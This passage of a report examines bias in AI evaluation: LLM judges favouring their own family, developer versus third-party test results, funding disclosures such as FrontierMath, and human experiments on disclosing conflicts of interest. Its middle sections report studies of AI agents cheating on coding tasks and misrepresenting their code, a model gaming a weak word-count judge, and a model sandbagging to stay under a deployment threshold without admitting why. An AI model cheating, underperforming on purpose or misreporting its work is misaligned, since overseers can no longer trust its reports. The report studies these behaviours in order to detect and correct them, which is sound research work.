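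A stricter rule excludes every judge from the same model family. Excluding judges can create a new error if the panel gives scores, because each model then faces different judges. Suppose three models write equally good answers, and as judges, one gives every answer a 9, another an 8 and the third a 7. If each model's own score is excluded, the most lenient judge's answer averages 7.5 and the strictest judge's averages 8.5. The strictest judge's answer ranks first only because that judge's low score is left out. Subtracting each judge's average from its scores first would fix this, but that is already a simple model of judge bias.

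Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem if the developer excludes both candidates' families from each comparison. With four families, that leaves two to judge each pair. Those two may also be poor judges. In this experiment, 55.4% of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places. Excluding families works best when many unrelated and competent judges are available.

### When a model reports on its own conduct

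A model can also report on what it did, for example by telling a user whether its code works. If the developer sets up training so that claiming success earns more reward than admitting failure, the model has a stake in claiming success. It may also have a stake in avoiding modification, because admitting failure can lead the developer to retrain it, but this matters only if the model tends to act in ways that prevent changes to itself.

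*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which AI agents cheated on programming tasks. The agents recognized the conflict with their instructions in 97% of episodes. They disclosed it at least partly in 55% but explained it clearly in only 30%, and they misrepresented the code in 22%. Some partial disclosures used neutral terms such as "compatibility value" for code that broke the specification.

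The researchers counted these behaviors only when two LLM judges agreed, so some counts may be too low. Disclosure also varied widely between models, and a reader would need a separate offset for each one. The reader could use an offset only to decide how much to trust a report that mentions no problems, because it can't recover what the model failed to disclose.

#### Rewarding only honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove a model's stake in judging its own work favorably. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the requirements for the answer, whether the answer met them, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated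 can therefore keep any reward it got for cheating and receive another for admitting it.

In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this rate as a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations, but if it did so in only a tenth, that figure rises to 44%.

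OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. When a user asked for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge missed more and more of the errors. The same judge scored the model's confessions, but these became more accurate, until they reported nearly all of the model's failures.

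Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model can be rewarded for cheating on a task and still be rewarded for confessing honestly. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard problem and a 50% chance of fooling the judge, cheating gets more reward on average. If a false denial in the confession also has a 50% chance of fooling the judge, honesty gets more reward when the judge accepts true admissions more than half the time. That should be easy when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated.

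This argument is weaker for subtle faults. A judge that slightly prefers its own style has no such line to point to, and may have no evidence of its bias. OpenAI found that most missed confessions happened because the model was confused by the instructions or didn't notice its mistake. Confessions can remove a model's reason to hide a fault it has found, but they don't make it better at finding faults.

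In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model more likely to link its bad behavior to a specific failure, but results seemed to get worse on a test for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to stay under the limit. The researchers considered most of these cases borderline, but the confessions left out the motive, which a reader would most need to know about an interested party.

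Developers could also restore the model's stake in what it confesses. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them to train away bad behavior. An admission would then lead to changes in the model, even if it didn't lower the reward at the time. The evidence on confessions so far comes mainly from small experiments by OpenAI, which has its own stake in the method.

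### When a model helps to check or build its own test

Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview review the draft findings on Opus 4.8, which avoided self-review but not family bias. Such bias could lead the reviewer not to mention something the draft left out, leaving no score to correct.

To measure favoritism, a developer could remove known findings from reports on its own model and on a rival's, then ask reviewers from both model families to find the gaps. If Mythos Preview found 80% of the gaps in the report on the rival and 50% in the report on its relative, while an unrelated reviewer did equally well on both, the difference would suggest favoritism. The test would need many reports, because some omissions are harder to spot than others.

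A model that helps build or repair its own test can bias the results in a different way. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Suppose 20 of a test's 500 tasks wrongly reject correct solutions. If a model looks for bugs only in the tasks it failed, it will fix the ones that lowered its own score and may leave others that lowered other models' scores. Its score could rise by up to 4 percentage points without any improvement in its abilities.

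A model's repairs to a test can favor that model without any intention to cheat, and barring the model from grading its own answers would not prevent this. The developer can instead record every repair and run several companies' models on the test before and after the repairs. If the repairs help the model that made them much more than they help the others, someone else should check the remaining tasks for bugs.

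## How should test results from developers, rivals and funded evaluators be labeled?

Most test results published with a new model come from the company that built it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced the evaluations in 75 system cards to the organizations behind them and to those organizations' funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some take money from developers whose models they help test. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. The study covers only disclosed ties, so there may be more.

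By contrast, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a live public database of published results, has 92% third-party entries and 8% first-party. Such databases draw heavily on leaderboards and research papers, which often give results for many models on the same test. System cards are a better guide to how much outside checking a particular release received.

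Evaluators that share a funder may share a bias, even when the funder is not a developer. Suppose two evaluators test the same model, each with a sampling error of 3 points and an uncertain bias with a standard deviation of 4 points. If their biases are independent, the average of their results has a standard error of 3.5 points. If both have the same bias because they depend on the same funder, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the standard error is 4.5 points. An analyst can allow for this only if the label names the funder. Epoch AI, a research group that runs several benchmarks, lists the donations of $70,000 or more that it has received, including $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

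### What evaluators disclose about themselves

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard record to accompany an evaluation. It covers who the auditors are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed the work. Its integrity section covers how the auditors were selected and who paid them.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced models, giving each part 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 1.25 for what the auditors tested but only 0.15 for integrity, which covers selection, conflicts of interest and contracts. That was the lowest average of any part. Three reports, all from developers, gave some information about integrity, and even these mostly described the people hired to provide human scores for comparison. The seven reports from outside evaluators, including the UK's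 AI Safety Institute and the research groups METR and Apollo Research, scored zero for integrity. Because the scores measure disclosure, a zero means that readers couldn't tell from the report whether the evaluator had a conflict of interest.

For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a website that adds context to existing scores. The paper covers 101,955 results for 5,816 models. Each result has a field that labels the evaluator's relationship to the model's developer as first-party, third-party or collaborative. Evaluators describe this relationship themselves.

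*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared database that the results come from. Its version of the field has "self" instead of "collaborative", for tests run by whoever submitted the record. A test that a developer runs and submits itself would fit both "self" and "first-party". In July 2026, the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* still listed the field's inconsistency as an open issue.

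### Why "third-party" is not enough

Even with a clear definition, the field would describe an evaluator's distance from the developer and leave out most stakes.

| Report | Likely value in the field | What the value leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI tests an OpenAI model on the FrontierMath benchmark | Third-party | OpenAI paid for the problems and owns them |
| OpenAI tests Claude | Third-party | OpenAI sells a competing product |
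| A testing firm evaluates a client's model | Third-party or collaborative | The client can hire another firm next time |
| METR reviews Anthropic using internal data | Third-party or collaborative | Anthropic can withhold evidence from the public |

One of the database's reviewers asked why the field covers the evaluator's relation to the model but not to the creators of the dataset. Another suggested recording the names of the evaluator, the dataset's creator, the model's creator and the contributor, so that software could work out their relationships. This would show that OpenAI is testing a rival's model when it evaluates Claude, but not that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, because Epoch AI created that dataset.

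A more useful label would record who ran the test, who paid for the test and its questions, who could see the questions or answers beforehand, and who could block publication. Some professions have rules restricting such ties, but a label can at least disclose them.

An evaluator can also depend on a developer without being paid. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside assessment relies on a few specialized private evaluators and a few government agencies. Experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues said that developers give outsiders access voluntarily. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report could therefore lose access to the next model, and a list of payments would not show that risk.

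The label "first-party" is also broad. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, would let internal assessors run some open-ended tests if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that did the original assessment. These assessors may be less biased than the product team, but both get the same label.

### Can the public record supply an offset?

To estimate how far developers favor their own models, an analyst needs results from both the developer and an outsider for the same model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found both first-party and third-party reports for only 180 of 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark, or 0.4%. For 98.2% of the combinations, only one party had reported results.

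Comparable reports often disagree. Reuel and colleagues grouped scores from different organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric. In 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range. The paper's much lower figure of 7.2% is the share of all combinations with several reporting parties that had such a gap, but many of those combinations apparently had no comparable scores. The live website, which has a larger collection, reports a 21% rate of disagreement between parties.

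These figures don't estimate bias, because the calculation doesn't account for which party gave the higher score. The share of large gaps would be the same whether developers' scores were 6 points too high in every case or 6 points too high in half and 6 points too low in the other half. The calculation also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 48 problems, solving three more problems in one run than in another would pass the 5% threshold.

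Scores also differ widely between organizations with no obvious stake in the result. Neither Hugging Face nor Arcadia Impact developed Llama 3.2, but Hugging Face reported a score of 20.9% for it on the benchmark MMLU-Pro, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so they may have tested different models. Batzner and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 or 48.8 on another benchmark depending on the software that ran the test.

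A useful offset would be the average difference between the developer's score and the outsider's (developer minus outsider), measured with the same settings. If these differences had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 180 of them would have a standard error of 0.7 points. If the 180 were divided equally among ten developers, each developer's average would be based on 18 differences and have a standard error of 2.4 points, which is too large to correct a close ranking.

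A bigger obstacle is that analysts often can't tell whether the settings matched. In the 180 combinations with both kinds of report, developers filled in none of the basic fields needed to rerun a test, such as maximum answer length, while outsiders filled in 16.6%. If developers usually allow their models longer answers, the average difference will include that advantage, however many reports the analyst collects.

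### Distorted results and withheld results

An analyst can use an offset to correct a distorted measurement, such as a failure rate that is consistently too low, but has no number to adjust when a result is withheld.

Suppose developer A runs six safety tests and publishes all six failure rates: 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 15%. Developer B runs eight tests, publishes the same six rates, and withholds the other two, 60% and 70%. Both reports carry the label "first-party".

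| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run | 6 | 8 |
| Average of published results | 10% | 10% |
| Average of all results | 10% | 23.8% |

Both developers have the same published results and the same labels, so any correction based on these must give both the same estimate. An analyst who thought the two cases equally likely would estimate 16.9%, which is too high for A and too low for B. Labeling the source more precisely doesn't help unless the label also describes what the source left out.

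If B disclosed that it had run eight tests, readers would know that two results were missing. Each missing rate must be between 0% and 100%, so readers could calculate that B's average across all eight tests lies between 7.5% and 32.5%. If B also named the missing tests, outsiders could try to run them.

An evaluator can reduce this problem by fixing its tests in advance. *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek by CAISI, a US government center that tests AI models. DeepSeek's model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but did worse on a held-out set that CAISI had committed beforehand to using. The commitment also guards against bias by CAISI, which is part of a rival country's government. CAISI could not drop tests after seeing DeepSeek do well on them, although it could still have chosen tests it expected to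 be hard for the model.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The following month, OpenAI said that its model o3 had solved just over 25% of them. According to Fortune (2025), earlier models had solved less than 2%.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to them and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose its involvement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch then announced the partnership but did not explain who owned the problems or could see the answers. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that contractors had not known about the funding and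 had assumed the problems would stay private. Epoch acknowledged that its contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

The label "funded by OpenAI" was therefore accurate, but it omitted OpenAI's access to the solutions. Funding may have given OpenAI influence over the benchmark, but access created a more direct risk because a developer could train its model on the solutions.

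Epoch AI later published more detailed labels and used held-out problems as a baseline to check whether access gave an advantage. Epoch's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* report the results. Tier 4 contains the benchmark's hardest problems.

| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved when OpenAI had the solutions | Solved when Epoch held them out |
|---|---|---|---|
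| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Epoch saw no evidence that GPT-5.2 Pro had overfitted to the problems OpenAI could see. It also found that neither of the differences between GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI could and could not see was statistically significant. On Tier 4, both models did better on the problems OpenAI could not see, the opposite of what training on the solutions would produce.

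But the test could easily miss a moderate advantage. The 10-point gap on Tiers 1–3 has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points. OpenAI also had the text of all the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, though not the solutions, which it could in principle have worked out.

The held-out problems in Tier 4 may be easier. Epoch could check this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's results with those of rivals' models, whose developers had no access to the solutions for either set. If a rival's model solved 20% of the visible problems and 60% of the held-out ones, it would score 40 points higher on the held-out set. GPT-5.4 Pro scored only 30 points higher, so it would have an apparent advantage of 10 points on the problems OpenAI could see.

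OpenAI's scores for its own models also differed from Epoch's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists several possible reasons besides bias. OpenAI may have given the models better tools or more computing time, and it used a version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch's had 290.

Labels can stay with the data when others reuse it. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the note on OpenAI's funding and access. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, a more basic fault that no funding label would have revealed.

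### A competitor's critique of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that Chatbot Arena's rules favored a few large companies. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models were on the leaderboard, so they had a stake in how it treated smaller developers.

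Singh and colleagues complained mainly that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's vote data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Companies could use this data to train models that suited the leaderboard's users.

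The leaderboard's operators, who had their own reputation to defend, disputed several of the figures. They replied that private testing was open to all developers and that they published scores only for released models. They considered it reasonable for a company to test several versions and release the one users liked best.

Both sides are partly right. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. This error disappears if the operators discard the early votes and collect new ones after the release. If they keep the early votes and these make up a quarter of the final total, about 5 points of the error remain. But if the versions differ in quality, choosing the best one also gives users a better model, and that part of the gain is real.

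Some of the critics worked for a competitor, which is a reason to check their claims, and many of those claims can be checked. The operators have records of how many versions each company tested and how many votes each version received. If the operators published those numbers, readers could estimate how much luck affected a score, no matter who raised the complaint.

The critics' position also let them run an experiment that would have been harder for an academic with no model to submit. They submitted identical copies of a Cohere model to the leaderboard and found that the copies received different scores. Excluding work by ranked companies would have removed the conflict of interest, but also this evidence.

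### When rivals test each other

In the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, each company's report would count as third-party when it described the other's models and first-party when it described its own. Both reports contained results that suited the company publishing them and results that didn't. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models in many tests, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse.

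Results that favor a rival are reassuring, but they don't measure bias. A better test would be for both companies to run the same evaluation on both sets of models. Suppose Anthropic's results put its own models 12 points ahead, and OpenAI's results put OpenAI's models 4 points ahead. The two sets of results then differ by 16 points, which is the sum of the companies' biases toward their own models.

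If the two companies are equally biased, each company's bias is 8 points and Anthropic's models lead by 4. If all the bias is Anthropic's, OpenAI's models lead by 4, and if it is all OpenAI's, Anthropic's models lead by 12. Two rivals can therefore show that there is bias between them and narrow the range of the true lead, but someone with no stake in either company has to test some of the same models to show how the bias is divided.

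The real exercise cannot provide even the total, because each company used its own tests. Some of the disagreement could come from what those tests measured. The prompts that OpenAI reused from attacks on its own models, for example, favored Claude. A fair label would therefore identify whose models the evaluators used to develop the tests, as well as who ran them.

### METR and the redacted evidence

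In the fall of 2026, METR published two assessments of Anthropic that drew on evidence the public could not see. The October review examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on goals its developer did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

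In November, METR used internal data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. On well-specified tasks, it put the pace at about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

Despite the redactions, readers were better informed than they would be about developer B, whose missing results nobody mentions. METR disclosed that evidence was missing, and in October it also disclosed that some of this evidence was worse for Anthropic than what the public could see. A reviewer who had seen all eight of developer B's results could likewise report that the two missing ones were much worse than the rest. Readers would then know that 10% was too low, even without the exact figures.

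Outsiders would still have to trust the reviewer's judgment. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. But a developer could give the same reason for hiding embarrassing evidence, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. For each redaction, a label could state the developer's reason, whether the reviewer accepts it, and whether the hidden evidence makes the conclusion stronger or weaker. A second reviewer, preferably one the developer did not choose, could check these statements in confidence.

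METR also has a stake, because it needs developers' cooperation to do this kind of work, but it still wrote that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. This is evidence that METR will publish unwelcome conclusions, though readers can't know whether it would have stated them more strongly if it didn't need access.

### Finding a failure and finding nothing

A rival or campaigner may want to make a model look bad, but if they publish a prompt that makes it fail, others can try the prompt. Once an independent tester reproduces the failure on the same version of the model, the finder's motives don't affect whether the failure is real.

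Models don't always give the same answer, so one failed attempt to reproduce a reported failure does not disprove it. If a failure occurs in 5% of attempts, 20 attempts have a 64% chance of producing it, and 60 attempts have a 95% chance. A red-team report should therefore give the failure rate along with the model version, prompt, settings and grading rules. The Frontier Model Forum notes that replication requires such documentation, and that security or trade secrets can make full replication impossible. A prompt that produces instructions for a weapon, for example, can go to a trusted tester instead of the public. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues for better ways to report flaws and coordinate the response.

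A tester's interest in the outcome still affects how representative the reported failures are. A rival who tries 10,000 prompts and publishes only the five that made the model fail has shown that the model can fail, but not that it often does. To estimate how often it fails, readers need the results of all 10,000 prompts.

A report of finding no flaw is harder to check than a report of finding one. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a serious flaw. A careful red team would find it 90% of the time, so if the team reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to 9%. A careless team would find it only 20% of the time, so the chance falls only to 44%. If the reader can't tell which kind of team did the work and considers both equally likely, the chance falls to 31%. If a careful team conceals half the flaws it finds, the chance falls only to 35%.

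Repeating the same unsuccessful prompts wouldn't resolve this, because prompts that nobody tried might still work. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results of adversarial testing depend heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even experts may miss new kinds of attack. It also warns reviewers against treating a failure to find problems as evidence that none exist.

The value of either kind of report depends on which result the source wanted:

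| Source | Reports a failure | Reports finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's developer | Credible, because it hurts the developer | Weak, unless readers can judge the effort |
| A rival | Others should rerun it, and may find it is rare | Stronger, because the rival had a reason to search hard |

A rival's failure to find a problem is strong evidence only if the rival had enough access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, most third-party evaluators have not had access to developers' live internal systems. If such an evaluator finds no problem with a company's internal safeguards, it may have lacked the access needed to see one.

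When testers report finding no problems, the label should therefore describe how they searched as well as their stake in the result. It should give the hours spent, the number and kinds of attempts, the testers' experience, the model version, and which safeguards were active. Numbers alone, however, can mislead. If 1,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.3%, but an attacker will choose prompts of a different kind.

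A more direct check is to measure how well the testers search. Someone else could plant ten weaknesses in a copy of the model without telling the red team what they are. A team that reports eight of them has shown some ability to detect that kind of weakness and some willingness to report it. The planted weaknesses would have to be as hard to find as real ones. The team also must not know which copy contains them, or it could work harder on that copy than on the model it was hired to test.

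## Do readers discount a report once its author's stake is disclosed?

A label that names a report's funder leaves readers to decide how much to discount the result. Such disclosure is the usual response to conflicts of interest, and *The Limits of Transparency* (2011) finds it across very different policies. According to Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, disclosure works only if readers can estimate how much the stake influenced the author and then correct for it. The disclosure itself must also do no harm that readers fail to correct.

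### The coin-jar experiment

In the 2005 article *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, which shares the dissertation's title, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested these conditions on 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were readers, who estimated the value of six jars of coins worth between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenters passed it to a random reader.

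Readers earned $5 if they came within 50 cents of the true value, less if they were further off, and nothing if they missed by more than $5. In one group, advisers earned money on the same scale. In the other two groups, advisers earned more when the reader guessed too high, up to $5.50 for an estimate more than $5 above the truth. Readers in one of these two groups saw a note in large bold type under the advice saying that the adviser's pay depended on how high the reader's estimate was. Readers in the other were not told this.

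| Average per jar | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Reader's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the reader's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Reader's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with an undisclosed stake inflated their advice by $3.68 compared with advisers paid for accuracy, and their readers' estimates rose by $2.60, about 71% of the inflation. When the note disclosed the stake, the inflation was $7.68 and estimates rose by $3.93, or 51% of it. Readers therefore discounted a larger share of the inflation after disclosure, but their estimates still rose more because the inflation had roughly doubled. Their estimates would have had to rise by only 34% of the inflation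 to end up no higher than those of readers who weren't told about the stake.

The increases in advice and in readers' errors were statistically significant, but the extra discounting was not (p = 0.11), and the fall in readers' earnings narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052).

The students also tended to underestimate the jars' value, which complicates the result. The true average was $18.16, so readers who saw the disclosure were almost exactly right on average, even though their individual guesses were further off. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses, which participants could judge better. Each adviser kept the same reader throughout, and advisers who had to disclose copied out the disclosure by hand.

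Compared with advisers paid for accuracy, advisers with an undisclosed stake suggested prices about $32,000 higher, and those who disclosed their stake suggested prices about $51,000 higher. This time readers discounted disclosed advice significantly more than undisclosed advice, but Cain reports that disclosure affected earnings much as it had with the coin jars.

### Why readers subtract too little

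People's estimates tend to move toward a number they have just seen, even when they know it is irrelevant, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an unpublished experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States. The answer was 281 million. The students first had to say whether it was above or below a suggested figure, either 422 million or 141 million. Some then read that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others read that this person wanted them to answer too low. The suggested figures strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

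Something similar happened in a mock trial that Cain cites. The judge told jurors that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence, yet the median award was $15 million when the plaintiff asked for $15–50 million and $50 million when the plaintiff asked for $50–150 million.

Even a reader who could ignore the number would have to estimate how much a particular author had distorted the truth. That depends on how tempting the stake was and how much the author cares about honesty, and the reader learns neither from the disclosure. Cain adds that most people think of bias as deliberate deception. They may see no reason to discount what an author says if the author seems sincere, although much bias is unconscious.

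Disclosure can also make people feel pressed to follow advice they distrust, according to findings cited in *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020). Once they know what the adviser stands to gain, refusing the advice can look like an accusation. The pressure eases when people can decide in private. A developer analyzing thousands of votes has little reason to feel this pressure, but an official who meets a company's staff every month might.

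*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports four follow-up studies. One confirmed that disclosure backfires when readers don't discount enough. Another found that showing readers biased and unbiased advice together, and pointing out the contrast, remedied the problem. The unbiased advice works like a small reference set, letting readers see how large the bias is.

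### Why advisers exaggerate more

The other two studies from 2011 examined why disclosure makes advice worse. One explanation is moral license, meaning that advisers feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect readers to discount it.

Much of the exaggeration in the coin-jar experiment was deliberate. Advisers also gave private estimates, which earned them up to $2 if accurate. Their advice exceeded those estimates by $3.32 when their stake was undisclosed and by $7.10 when it was disclosed.

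The two explanations have different implications for an AI developer who corrects annotators' votes. A strategic annotator has to know the size of the correction to cancel it out. An annotator held back by guilt might exaggerate more just from learning that a correction exists, because dealing with the bias now seems to be someone else's responsibility.

### When disclosure improves advice

The advisers in these experiments could not give up their stake. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) tested what happens when advisers can. Advisers saw a grid of 900 dots and knew how many were filled in. Readers saw only nine of the dots and earned $5 if they guessed the number of filled dots to within ten.

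In the first experiment, advisers earned more if readers guessed too high, and had no choice about this incentive. Disclosure again made the advice more biased, from an average of 29 dots too high without disclosure to 92 dots too high with it. Readers said they trusted the advice less when the stake was disclosed, but their estimates were 86 dots higher than without disclosure.

In the second experiment, advisers could choose to be paid $5 if the reader guessed accurately or $10 if the reader guessed at least 100 dots too high. The $10 option, which created a conflict of interest, was chosen by 63% of advisers when readers would not learn of the choice and 33% when they would. With disclosure, average bias fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of readers who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Most advisers who turned down the conflict gave an ethical reason.

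Advisers who chose the conflict did not exaggerate significantly more when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people find it harder to excuse themselves for a conflict they chose. Strategic exaggeration does not obviously explain this result, because these advisers could still expect readers to discount their advice. But only 17 advisers chose a conflict they had to disclose, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

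A third experiment let some advisers decide whether to disclose. All 65 who had turned down the conflict of interest disclosed that, while 9 of the 20 who had accepted it stayed silent. Readers rated silent advisers 2.56 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.78 for those who disclosed either choice. Milgrom's unraveling argument depends on this skepticism, but the experimenters had told readers whenever an adviser chose not to disclose. People may not notice silence on their own. Sah and Loewenstein cite evidence that movies withheld from critics earn more than movies with bad reviews, because some moviegoers don't ask why there are no reviews.

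Requiring an organization that tests AI models to publish its income might prevent some conflicts, because the organization can refuse a developer's money, but a developer can't avoid having a stake in its own model. Large payments may also continue despite disclosure. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, by Deck and Tracy, cites a study of American states that publish drug companies' payments to doctors. Payments fell for doctors who had accepted less than $100 and rose for those who had accepted more.

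#### Does a reputation keep advisers honest?

Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, also found that disclosure can make advice more biased, but the effect shrank or reversed as advisers gained experience and had a reputation to protect.

Deck and Tracy tested the effect of reputation in an experiment with 72 people, using a choice between two jars of coins. Advisers earned $0.75 whenever a client chose them and another $0.50 if the client took jar A. Clients rated advisers with one to five stars, and later clients saw the average. One extra star over a rival raised an adviser's chance of being chosen by about 32 percentage points.

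Advisers showed no measurable bias toward jar A when clients did not know about the bonus, but they valued the same jar 51.7 cents higher as jar A than as jar B when clients knew. Reputation therefore removed the bias only when the bonus was not disclosed.

The exaggeration was small relative to the jars' average value of nearly $18, and it probably made clients only about 4 percentage points less likely to choose jar B. But clients who knew about the bonus were about 12 points less likely to choose jar B than clients who received the same estimates but didn't know about it. Deck and Tracy suggest that some clients wanted to help the adviser earn more. They also caution that the bonus was small compared with what advisers earned from being chosen, so reputation might not restrain someone with a larger stake.

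#### Which experiments resemble practice?

In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that disclosure works best in experiments where lies are unrealistically easy to spot. Koch and Schmidt gave advisers a narrow range containing the true value, and many recommended values outside it. Readers learned the truth after each round, so they often knew that the adviser had lied. In the coin-jar experiment, the range was so wide that an adviser who suggested $24 could have been sincere. Cain and Banker think medicine is more like the coin-jar experiment, because a doctor with ties to a drug company may honestly believe that its drug is best.

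Cain co-wrote the coin-jar study, so he also has a stake in this argument. But the ranges do differ, as the published designs show. That difference doesn't explain all of the contrary evidence. Advisers in Deck and Tracy's experiment could also claim to have misjudged a jar, but having a reputation kept them honest as long as nobody disclosed their bonus.

AI evaluation includes both situations. Outsiders can expose a false score on a public test, but an annotator who always picks their employer's answer in close calls can defend each vote, much as an adviser in the experiments by Cain and colleagues could defend an estimate of the value of a jar of coins. Those experiments are therefore the better guide for such votes.

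### Do experts do better?

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) tested doctors, who, unlike students guessing the value of coins, are trained to judge evidence. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to about 500 American internists, and 269 answered. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, each read three summaries, which differed in how rigorous the trial was and who had paid for it: a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or a funder the summary did not name.

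The doctors recognized good methods. According to MDedge, a medical news site, they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a trial of low rigor than after one of medium rigor. When a drug company had funded the trial, they were 32% less likely to prescribe the drug than when the summary named no funder, and about half as likely to do so as after a trial funded by the NIH. They discounted industry-funded trials by similar amounts whether the trials were rigorous or not.

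The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, asks whether the doctors were rational to discount industry trials. They could have been, since a company can withhold data or leave a bad trial unpublished without readers of the summary knowing. But the doctors had no way to know how large the discount should be. Applying the same discount to every industry trial would also be too harsh on trials with published plans and data, which leave less room for hidden faults.

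Other trials found no clear effect of disclosure on doctors. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists rated an invented trial about as credible and relevant whether or not they learned that industry had paid for it, despite the views they expressed about drug companies. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no significant change in general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions. They rated the treatment's benefit lower when the abstract stated both the funding and the authors' conflicts, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06).

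#### A test on real peer review

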